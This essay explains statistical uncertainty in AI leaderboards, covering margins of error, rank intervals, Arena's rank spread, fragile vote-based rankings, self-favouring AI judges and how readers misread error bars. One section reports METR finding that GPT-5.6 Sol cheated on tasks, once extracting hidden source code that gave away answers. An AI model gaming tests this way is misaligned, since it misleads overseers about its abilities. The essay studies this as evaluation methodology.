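Once a leaderboard's maker has chosen the tests and weights, sorting the models by their exact averages gives a ranking. A second run with fresh prompts might give a different ranking. In the three-model example, adjacent models differ by only four safe responses out of 800.

Statistical methods can help decide how much of such an order to believe. Most of the evidence below comes from AI leaderboards that measure ability or popularity, and some of the methods come from rankings of neighbourhoods, hospitals and countries, but the arithmetic is the same for safety scores.

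### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the test could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. For a share p of safe responses to n independent prompts, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Model A kept to permitted actions in 62% of 200 tasks, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. The standard errors for its other three categories are 1.4, 2.1 and 1.9 points. To get the standard error of the average, the group squares the four figures, adds them, takes the square root and divides by four, which gives 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

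| Model | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0 | 1.2 | 82.7 to 87.3 |
| B | 84.5 | 1.3 | 82.0 to 87.0 |
| C | 84.0 | 1.3 | 81.5 to 86.5 |

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between them:

standard error of A − B = √((standard error of A)² + (standard error of B)²)

For A and B, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points, more than three times the half-point gap itself. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 points in B's favour to 3.9 points in A's. If all true scores were equally plausible before the test (a "flat prior"), the probability that A is ahead of B on this average is about 0.61. Even for someone who accepts the tests and the weights, the probability that A is the safest of the three is only about 0.5, and the probability that C is the safest is nearly 0.2.

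The group could test more prompts. Suppose it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if the gap is real. If each model gets its own independent prompts, the number needed per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance for A + variance for B) / gap²

The variance of a single response, averaged over the four categories, is 0.109 for A and 0.131 for B. For a gap of 0.005, n is about 75,000, nearly a hundred times as many prompts as the group used. With 800 prompts, the group can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. Most users wouldn't care about a difference of one safe response in 200, so reporting that the test can't separate A from B takes less work and is more honest.

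All of this depends on Miller's assumption about the pool, which for safety prompts means the prompts that this group might have written. The interval describes what would happen with more prompts from that pool, but it doesn't cover attacks that nobody in the group has imagined.

### Shared prompts, related prompts and repeated attempts

The figure of 75,000 falls if both models answer the same prompts. A difficult prompt then tends to hurt both of them, and that part of the luck cancels when the group subtracts one model's result from the other's, prompt by prompt. Miller gives the formula for this paired comparison:

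(standard error of A − B)² = (standard error of A)² + (standard error of B)² − 2 × r × (standard error of A) × (standard error of B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.7 to 1.2 points, and the group needs about 38,000 prompts instead of 75,000. Miller calls this a "free" reduction because it needs no extra testing. But an outsider can't calculate the smaller standard error from two published averages, so a leaderboard has to publish the paired differences or the result on each prompt.

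Related prompts, by contrast, widen the intervals. Safety tests often include several rewordings of the same harmful request. If the group's 200 prompts in each category were 20 requests with ten wordings each, and a model always passed or failed all ten together, the 200 prompts would carry only as much information as 20. The standard errors would be 3.2 times as large, and A's interval would be about 15 points wide.

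Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three tests whose questions come in groups. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times the naive one on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, and only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. If the correct standard error is three times the naive one, the test needs nine times as many questions to be as precise as the naive one implies.

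Repeated attempts at one prompt form a group too. In Arena's December safety test, each model tried 735 dangerous requests five times, for 3,675 runs. Miller gives an example in which requests range evenly from ones a model always passes to ones it always fails. If Arena's requests were spread that way, the 3,675 runs would measure a model's pass rate about as precisely as 1,575 different requests tried once each. That is still more precise than trying each of the 735 requests once, and repeating a request is often easier than writing a new one.

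Makers could also steady the scores by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can make the results noisier. In a safety test, a model that gives a harmful answer in three tries out of ten at ordinary settings might also refuse every time at the lowest temperature, so its score would miss the harmful answers.

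### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Many readers compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance if the intervals don't overlap, but it may still be real if they do.

The reason is that the check adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were likely to be wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, which would take two unlucky results at once. For two models with the same standard error s, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92s, but the difference is already significant in an ordinary test at 2.77s. With standard errors of 1.25 points, as in the example, any gap between about 3.5 and 4.9 points would be significant even though the intervals overlap. Waiting for the intervals to separate means using a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% instead of the usual 5%. Pairing makes the mismatch worse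 because it makes the test of the difference more sensitive but leaves the separate intervals unchanged.

The intervals of real models can overlap even when the gap between their scores is unlikely to be due to chance. In December 2025, the company behind Arena released the code that computes its scores, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* shows the result of a basic fit to votes it had published in July. OpenAI's o3 scored 1079, with an interval from 1073 to 1086. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1067, with an interval from 1059 to 1075. The intervals overlap by two points, but the 12-point gap between the scores is 2.3 times its standard error, treating the two errors as independent. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

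### Intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a model's score doesn't directly give one for its rank, because the rank also depends on every other model's score. If two models' true scores are almost equal, a tiny measurement error in either one can reverse their order. Where many models have similar scores, the same error can move a model five places.

Economists and health researchers faced this problem before it arose in AI leaderboards. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed methods for it that apply to rankings of neighbourhoods by social mobility, countries by school results and hospitals by waiting times. The software package *csranks* (2024) can apply several such methods to a table of scores and standard errors.

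Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, adapt this approach to AI models. They test each pair of models on the same data and count the clear results:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

worst possible rank = number of models − number of models significantly worse

A model on a list of 50 faces 49 comparisons, and some would look significant by luck. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore use Holm's procedure, which demands stronger evidence from each comparison when there are more of them. For Models A, B and C, with unpaired tests, the method gives these rank intervals:

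| Category | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 1–2 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Honesty under pressure | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3 |
| Resisting hidden instructions | 1 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| Keeping to permitted actions | 3 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Plain average | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

The data support no order at all on the average, although they show clearly that A is worst at keeping to permitted actions, B at refusing and C at honesty. A leaderboard that publishes only the overall order reports the one comparison that its data can't settle. (On hidden instructions A is alone in first place while B's interval still includes first. A's lead over B is a borderline result, and it passes the correction applied to A's comparisons but narrowly fails the one applied to B's.)

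The more familiar way to get a rank interval is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, ranks the models in each, and reports the range that contains, for example, the middle 95% of a model's ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these ranges contained the true rank 98% of the time when all the models truly differed, but only 66% of the time when some were truly tied. If A, B and C were equally safe, the true rank of each would be the whole range from 1 to 3, and an interval of "1 to 2" for any of them would be wrong. The method with pairwise tests still contained the true ranks 98% of the time when there were ties. Exact ties are rare in practice, but the bootstrap's failure matters because near-ties are common at the top of a leaderboard, where readers look first.

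Neuhof and Benjamini also distinguish a model's rank on the tests already run from the rank it would have on a new test. To predict the new rank, they take the model's rank intervals on all the tests, discard the most extreme ends, and use the range that remains. The guarantee is weak when there are few tests. With four categories, as in the example, the prediction for a fifth is guaranteed to hold only about 55% of the time, even though the predicted range runs from first to last for every model. Reducing this part of the error to 5% would take 39 tests.

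The guarantee also assumes that the new test comes from the same source as the old ones, which is probably false if it measures a new kind of dangerous behaviour. When a model is firmly in first place on six safety tests, its narrow interval therefore overstates how confident readers can be about the seventh.

### Arena's two rank columns

Until November 2025, Arena showed ties in its rank column. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share a rank. Arena then switched to a "raw rank", which orders models by score and gives each a different number, and moved the ties to a second column, the rank spread. Arena said the change would make rankings easier to interpret and more accurate in reflecting uncertainty.

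The best rank in the spread is calculated with the same count as the old rule. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval has an upper bound higher than the model's own lower bound. The table shows both ranks for some of the top ten models in the July 2025 votes, counting only those ten models.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
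| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 3 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 4 | 2–9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1067 | 1059–1075 | 9 | 4–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055–1067 | 10 | 6–10 |

There were good reasons for the change. The old rule gave each model its best possible rank, so five of these ten models would have tied for second place despite scores ranging from 1075 to 1098. It also favored models with few votes, because their wide intervals made it hard for any rival to count as better. The two columns together contain more information than the old one.

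The spread is also more conservative than its crude construction suggests. Because it relies on overlapping intervals, it misses some real differences between pairs of models, but that strictness partly offsets the higher chance of false differences when many models are compared. For o3, Holm's procedure, which corrects for multiple comparisons, gives the same spread of 2 to 9.

Arena wrongly says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule, o3 (2–9) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (6–10) are tied, although their score intervals don't overlap and the gap between their scores is four times its standard error. A rank spread shows which ranks one model could hold. To tell whether one model beats another, a reader needs the difference between their scores and the standard error of that difference.

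Someone who reads only the rank column now learns less about the uncertainty in the ranking than before the change. On the text leaderboard of early September 2026, the old column would have shown Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two points apart, tied for first place. The new one ranks them first and second, though the probability that Fable 5 is truly ahead is only about 0.73. A newsletter that copies the new column gives no sign of this uncertainty, whereas copying the old one preserved the ties. Nobody appears to have tested what Arena's readers conclude from either version, which is a separate question from how people interpret intervals.

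### First place by two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, checked the order another way, by asking how few votes they would have to delete to change which model comes first. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones, and recalculated all the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

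Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

| Source of results | Deleted to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
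| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

Both of the decisive votes were upsets: GPT-4-1106-preview lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Arena's formula gives upsets more weight because it changes scores in proportion to how surprising a result is. If a model should win 95% of votes against a weak opponent, a loss moves its score about 19 times as much as a win. A single vote from someone who misread an answer or had unusual taste can therefore count for more than a dozen ordinary votes.

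These results don't make Arena's rankings meaningless. Huang and colleagues searched tens of thousands of votes for the two whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The basketball rankings are nearly as fragile, and few people would call a league table based on a hundred thousand games worthless. The deletions reveal a near-tie between two models, which a test of the difference between them should also reveal. Unlike the test, the deletions also identify particular votes that someone can then read and judge.

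More votes don't necessarily fix the problem. GPT-4-1106-preview, for example, had taken part in more comparisons than any other model. Rankings based on confidence intervals were fragile too, since a model alone in first place could lose that position after a few deletions. MT-bench's rankings were much less fragile, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so the leaders may be further apart.

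### AI judges that favour their own answers

The calculations so far assume that the individual results are right on average. But on many safety leaderboards, an AI model judges whether each response was safe, and its mistakes may be biased in one direction. Using more prompts doesn't correct this bias. Suppose the judge in the three-model example adds two points to Model B's average because B comes from the same developer as the judge. With 75,000 prompts per model, the group would confidently report that B leads A by 1.5 points, give or take 0.35, when B isn't actually ahead.

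Arena reported on 30 September 2026 that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those responses. If people chose a model's answers half the time, the model itself would choose them 85% of the time. People are imperfect judges too, but they have no stake in which company wrote an answer, so the comparison is a reasonable starting point.

This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may actually be better than the others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, Claude Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers. But it inflated its own scores by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other judges also ranked Opus first. Every judge in the study showed some self-preference, though the amount varied widely.

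Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how to separate a judge's bias toward its own model family from the quality of the answers. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), with judges from each family comparing answers from all four. No judge marked its own answers, so the answers from its family came from other models. Measured by how much more often a judge supported its own family than the others, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, but Qwen's answers were also the best and Yi's the worst.

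They therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also 7.6 points. The poor quality of Yi's answers had hidden a bias just as large as Qwen's. Across all four families the average was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. (The 9,312 judgments came from only 194 prompts, so the researchers resampled whole prompts to get this interval, much as Miller recommends.)

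Under Arena's formula, going from 50% to 56.7% of the votes corresponds to a gain of about 47 points, three times the gap between first and tenth place on the September text leaderboard. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which, unlike Arena, uses an AI judge, 6.7 percentage points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten. The four model families are small and old by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current judges. Part of the cause probably still applies, though. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this removed about 61% of the measured preference.

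Some published findings of self-preference are probably mistaken. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't solve a problem is likely to choose a wrong answer to it, whichever model wrote that answer. When they compared cases where a judge wrongly chose its own answer with cases where it wrongly chose another model's, only 51% of the original findings remained significant. This objection applies less to Awuni and colleagues' design, which compares judges on the same answers. Adding two people's verdicts to the analysis didn't weaken the result, but this was a rough check because the two agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

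A judge's choice can also depend on which answer comes first. In Awuni and colleagues' data, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Showing every pair in both orders cancels this error. To counter family bias, a leaderboard can use judges from several developers and exclude each judge when a model from its own family is being tested. Readers of Arena's Alignment Index and December safety leaderboard need to know which models did the judging and how the rankings change with a different judge.

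### How the scoring rule moves the result

Scoring rules can shift results even more than judges do. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR uses software tasks and rates each by how long a skilled person needs. Its headline figure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model's ability was hard to measure because it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

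METR then had to decide what a successful cheat counts as.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

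Each interval shows how much the estimate might change with other tasks under the same rule. None of them accounts for the choice of rule, which is why the third estimate is nearly seven times the upper limit of the first. The model's rank also depends on that choice. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would have put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

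METR's usual rule is easy to defend, since a model that cheats on a task hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the rule may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks properly if it hadn't found a shortcut. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

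Safety tests also involve such choices, such as whether an agent fails if it asks permission halfway through a forbidden task. In the three-model example, a stricter rule that turned five of A's borderline responses into failures and left B's unchanged would put B first. A maker can check whether the ranking depends on the rule by scoring the same transcripts under each reasonable rule and publishing all the results, as METR did.

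## Showing uncertainty so that readers use it

Even when a leaderboard's uncertainty intervals are all calculated correctly, readers may be too sure that Model A is safer than Model B. Some leaderboards don't show the intervals, and others put them where visitors have to search for them. Intervals that are clearly displayed are still easy to misread.

The examples of hidden intervals below come from current AI leaderboards. The experiments on how people read uncertainty used things like election polls, unemployment figures and an invented game, and none involved AI models.

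### Where leaderboards put the uncertainty

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a contest between systems that detect hallucinations, or invented content, in models that interpret images. Its final ranking table includes several measures of uncertainty, much more than most leaderboards show.

| Leaderboard | Subject | Uncertainty shown with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSafeAI's Alignment Index | Safety | None, only a note that "scores are indicative" |
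| Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* | Safety | A ± value, and a wider interval on hovering |
| Arena's text leaderboard | Users' votes | A ± value and the rank spread |
| Arena's Coding Index | Ability | No column for it in the main table |
| SHROOM-Visions | Hallucination detectors | Intervals for score and rank, and a probability for each pair of neighbours |

On EuroSafeAI's list, the models ranked ninth to twelfth all have an overall score of 71. Readers see four different ranks but can't tell how easily repeating the evaluation might reorder the models. EuroSafeAI advises caution in a note, but readers still can't tell whether a score could be off by one point or by ten.

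Prolific does better, though the interval it shows first is the less cautious one. A second interval, which appears on hovering, allows for related results within each category of behaviour and is typically wider. If two models average 4.50 and 4.28 out of 5, each give or take 0.10, the gap is about three times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the intervals shown on hovering are twice as wide, the gap is only one and a half times its standard error, which is weak evidence. Visitors on phones, who can't hover, may see only the first interval. For people comparing two models, Prolific also tests the difference on the scenarios they share and labels its size from "negligible" to "large", which shows whether the models differ more directly than either interval does.

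In November 2025 Arena wrote that it had always reported confidence intervals alongside its scores. A year later, the main table of its Coding Index had columns for score, cost and time, but none for an interval. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was third with 1,329 and Gemini 4 Neon fourth with 1,327. The table's only hint that their order was uncertain was the word "Preliminary" beside Gemini.

The SHROOM-Visions organisers resampled their data 25,000 times to test how stable the ranking was, and warned that "the leaderboard alone can give a misleading impression of fine-grained distinctions". But their table includes a confusing column, defined as the probability that a system outranks the one below it. The values are about 0.35 to 0.47 among the top teams, although a higher-scoring system should normally win more than half of the resamples. They also describe 0.35 as approaching statistical significance,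 which makes sense only if the number is the chance that the order is wrong. Readers who take the definition literally would conclude that the lower-ranked system is probably better.

### What people see in error bars

Charts usually show an interval as an error bar, a line extending above and below the average. Even people who publish such charts have trouble with them. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure until the difference between two averages with error bars looked just statistically significant. Many of the 473 participants had "severe misconceptions". They didn't adequately distinguish bars showing a 95% confidence interval from bars showing one standard error, or recognize that it matters whether the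 two averages are independent.

Mistaking one kind of error bar for another can reverse a reader's conclusion. Suppose two models each have a standard error of 1.25 points and their scores differ by 3.5 points, just enough to be statistically significant. Their 95% intervals would overlap by about 1.4 points, but bars of one standard error would leave a gap of 1 point. A reader who relies on overlap would see no difference if the chart showed 95% intervals and a clear difference if it showed standard errors.

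Error bars often lack labels, too. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) looked at 46 papers from a visualisation conference that displayed averages, and found unlabelled error bars in 22. A ± sign is just as ambiguous. Prolific's page uses it for a confidence interval in the rankings and for a standard deviation in a table about the judges. Prolific labels both, but the labels may be lost when somebody copies the numbers into a slide.

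Bars cause a further problem because they look like containers. Newman and Scholl showed in 2012 that when a bar shows an average, people consider a value inside the bar more likely than one equally far above it. Correll and Gleicher tested whether this "within-the-bar bias" also affects predictions. They showed 96 people 36 charts each, presented as polls, snowfall forecasts or predictions for investment funds. Each chart had an average, a margin of error and a red dot marking a possible outcome, and participants judged how likely that outcome was. With bars, participants rated dots below the average as more likely than dots above it. The bias wasn't significant for displays that look the same above and below the average, such as violin plots, which are widest at the most probable values.

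The bias doesn't seem to depend on the more basic mistake of reading the top of a bar as the highest value in the data. In *Perception of means in bar charts*, Reimann found the bias without that mistake.

On a leaderboard, the effect of this bias would depend on whether the bars show safe or unsafe responses. Model A averages 85% safe responses, with an interval from 82.7% to 87.3%. Readers of a bar chart might think 83% is more likely than 87%, and so judge the model a little too harshly. If the chart showed A's 15% unsafe responses instead, the same bias would make a failure rate of 13% seem more likely than 17%, and readers would think A safer than it is.

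Replacing a chart's error bars with a written margin of error isn't a good solution. In a second experiment, Correll and Gleicher gave 48 people a possible election result in words and asked whether the candidate would do better or worse than that. Half saw a bar with an error bar, and the other half saw a bar with the margin of error only in the text. People were expected to trust the poll's average, and so to predict that the candidate would do worse than any result above it. They followed the average in 91.6% of trials with the error bar, but in only 62.2% without it. They were also more confident without it, with an average rating of 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.9.

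A ± column in a ranking resembles the second version, though it may be less harmful. The participants had to picture the text's numbers on a chart, whereas leaderboard readers can compare two numbers directly in a table. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because leaderboard makers add margins of error to make readers less sure.

The leaderboard's maker can also do the comparison for readers. According to Correll and Gleicher, the Associated Press advises journalists to report that a candidate is leading only if the lead is more than twice the margin of error. Under that rule, Claude Fable 5's two-point lead in September, with a margin of 5 points, would have had to exceed 10 points to be reported. The rule is stricter than a proper test of the difference, so it would also hide some real leads. But readers would get a statement about the lead itself, which they don't get from two separate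 margins.

### Watching the order change

An animation can show how certain a ranking is. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested a display in which each frame shows one possible outcome. A line jumps to a new position every 0.4 seconds, so the viewer sees how far it moves and how often one quantity is higher than another.

The researchers divided 288 people equally among three groups, which saw animations, violin plots or error bars. They told participants that scientists had measured chemicals in vials of sea water, and asked how many vials out of 100 contained more of chemical B than of chemical A. The final question was how many contained more of B than of both A and C.

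| Correct answer | Average error, animation | Average error, violin plot | Average error, error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 points | 37 points | 38 points |
| 76% | 13 points | 35 points | 42 points |
| 96% | 9 points | 45 points | 54 points |
| 85% (A and B rise and fall together) | 10 points | 63 points | 60 points |
| 66% (B exceeds both A and C) | 14 points | 37 points | 36 points |

The correct answer was 96%, so an average error of 54 points means that many people were far from it. Some with static charts answered below 50%, which can't be right for these data because B had the higher average. But when the measurements were widely spread, people watching the animation were worse at estimating a single average, with an error of 9.6 units against 2.1 for those with error bars.

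The fourth row has a parallel on leaderboards, since the errors of two models that answer the same prompts tend to rise and fall together. Separate intervals for each model don't show this correlation, but simulated results can include it. If the correlation between the errors of Models A and B were 0.5, the chance that A has the higher true average would rise from about 61% to 66%.

However, *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) later found that people did about equally well with animations and with error bars that showed the spread of individual outcomes. Few participants gave an answer on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers suspect that an easy first question, whose answer was 50%, had pointed them in the right direction. If so, much of the animation's earlier advantage came from helping people see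 which quantity was ahead. A ranked list already shows readers which model is ahead, so an animated leaderboard might help them less than the sea-water results suggest.

Movement can also bother viewers. Northwestern Engineering's *How data visualizations can clarify and confound uncertainty* quotes an article saying that one constantly moving display "made many viewers anxious". A pause button would help, and so would a still picture of a few dozen simulated rankings, though neither experiment tested the still version.

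### A narrow interval around a 96% safe rate

Hofman and colleagues mainly studied another mistake. A confidence interval for an average shrinks with more data, but the spread of individual outcomes doesn't. With enough measurements, a scientist can know the average height of men to the millimetre, even though men differ in height by many centimetres.

In the first experiment, participants imagined competing to slide a boulder across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Single slides varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. One group saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages. These were based on 1,000 slides per boulder, so they were only about 2 metres wide and didn't overlap. The other group saw intervals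 containing 95% of single slides, which ran from 70 to 130 metres for the standard boulder.

Among the 1,743 people analyzed, those who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those who saw the spread of slides thought it would win 67% of the time. The first group would pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder and the second 50, although its expected benefit was only 17.5. When the captions described both kinds of interval, the groups would pay 72 and 54, which reduced the difference between them from 30 Ice Dollars to 18.

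A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, gave similar results. Stretching the axis of the confidence-interval chart to cover the full range of slides helped somewhat. When the special boulder's advantage grew from 4 metres to 16, the average estimate of its chance of winning rose by only 3 percentage points among people who saw confidence intervals, compared with 10 among those who saw individual outcomes.

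A large safety test could mislead people in the same way. If a model responds safely to 96% of 20,000 harmful requests, the 95% interval runs from about 95.7% to 96.3%. The estimate of the rate is precise, but readers could take the narrow interval to mean that the model behaves almost identically in each conversation. The model still gives a harmful answer to one request in 25, and at that rate somebody who makes 50 different requests has about an 87% chance of getting at least one. The interval also doesn't measure how much damage the harmful answers could do.

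Suppose a second model scores 94% on another 20,000 requests. If the results are independent, both models respond safely or both fail in about 90% of single requests. The first does better in 5.8% and the second in 3.8%. A reader who sees only that the two intervals are far apart might expect the first model to be safer nearly every time. A person choosing a model for one conversation would gain very little from the difference, but it matters across millions of requests because the second model fails 50% more often.

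An average mark hides more than a percentage does. A model that always gets 4 out of 5 has the same average as one that gets 5 three quarters of the time and 1, the mark for severe or harmful behaviour, the rest of the time. In Prolific's check of its judges, Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 450 transcripts an average mark of 4.06. If the transcripts are treated as independent, the margin of error for that average is only about 0.13, but the marks' standard deviation was 1.39. A leaderboard maker could put the share of 1s and 2s next to the average, so that readers see how often a model did badly.

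A model's rank can similarly be precise on each test without being stable across tests. As Neuhof and Benjamini point out, more data on each test narrows the range of ranks a model could have on that test, but doesn't necessarily make its rank more similar from one test to another. Even with 20,000 prompts per category, Model A could still rank near the top on honesty and last on permitted actions.

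### Do caveats confuse people or cost trust?

In *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers to find out why they leave uncertainty out. Hullman also examined 612 charts from news sites, statistical agencies and research organisations. Of these, 449 presented data from which readers would draw wider conclusions, but only 14 showed any uncertainty.

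Most of the chart makers Hullman surveyed believed that charts should show uncertainty more often than they do. The most common reason for omitting it, given by 62% of those who answered the question, was not wanting to confuse or overwhelm viewers. Others were not having the information (47%) and not knowing how to calculate it (26%). Only 17% said they didn't want to make the data seem questionable. Hullman recruited the respondents through Twitter, so the percentages may not apply to chart makers in general.

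The experiments with error bars show that it is reasonable to worry about confusing readers. But a number without its uncertainty can also mislead them. One of Hullman's respondents left out the uncertainty because the data weren't reliable and the uncertainty "seemed too big", which is when readers most need to see it. Another worried about competing with analysts who never mention uncertainty and so seem more certain. A leaderboard maker could easily face the same pressure if a rival announces a clear winner.

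The worry about trust has weaker support. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. Some people read a figure alone, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, while others read it with a range or a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

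| Compared with a plain figure | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| With a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| With a sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

These are the pooled results of the online experiments, in standard deviations. Giving a range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and barely reduced their trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced both more. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but didn't trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less than other readers did.

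Leaderboard makers should want readers to lose some trust in an uncertain number. A display has failed if no reader becomes less confident in Model A's lead after learning that it might be due to chance.

The way a leaderboard expresses uncertainty can affect whether readers notice it and how much they trust the figure. In the third experiment, with 1,200 people, adding only the word "estimated" didn't make a figure seem more uncertain. EuroSafeAI's "indicative" might have just as little effect. If readers notice it, they have a vague warning with no range, the kind that lowered trust most. In the same experiment, writing "±99,000" after a figure lowered trust in it by about half a point out of 7, and so did giving a range with no central figure. Giving the figure followed by the two ends of its range had no significant effect. In the fourth experiment, on migration figures, neither the ±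 nor the figure followed by its range significantly lowered trust, so this is only a modest reason to prefer "85.0 (82.7 to 87.3)" to "85.0 ± 2.3".

More troubling for leaderboards, the second experiment found that people judged a number about equally uncertain whether its range was half the original width, the original width or twice that width. They noticed that the number was uncertain but didn't use the size of the range. The researchers suggest that, without context, participants couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow. A leaderboard can supply that context by comparing the margin of error with the lead. For Models A and B, it could state that the lead is 0.5 points and the margin of error on that lead is 3.4 points.

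### Four displays of Models A, B and C

The same averages can be shown in several forms, and readers are likely to misread each form in a different way. To produce the last row below, the group would use the measured scores and standard errors to draw a plausible true average for each model, then rank the three models, and repeat the process. The counts are approximate.

| Display | What readers see | Wrong inference it invites |
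|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | A 85.0, B 84.5, C 84.0 | The test has shown that A is the safest |
| Bars with 95% intervals | A 82.7–87.3, B 82.0–87.0, C 81.5–86.5 | Overlap proves that the models are equally safe |
| Rank intervals | All three 1–3 | Every rank is equally likely for each model |
| 100 simulated orders | A, B, C 30 times; B, A, C 21; A, C, B 21; C, A, B 11; B, C, A 10; C, B, A 7 | The models keep changing, or A is safe about half the time |

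Some experimental evidence supports the claim that readers misread bars. The other claims are guesses about how people would respond, since none of the experiments used these displays.

Rank intervals show how uncertain the ranking by average is, but not how likely each rank is. A came first in about 51% of the simulations and last in about 17%. Readers could also take "1–3" for all three models to mean that the test found no differences between them, even though A is clearly the worst at keeping to permitted actions.

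The published ranking is the most common of the six simulated orders, but it comes up less than a third of the time. People who watch only 20 frames of the animation would get at best a rough idea of how often each result occurs. A would come first in about 10 of them, but anything from 6 to 14 would be unsurprising. The maker should therefore print the totals beside the animation. Readers also need to know that the changes in order represent uncertainty about the scores, not changes to the models.

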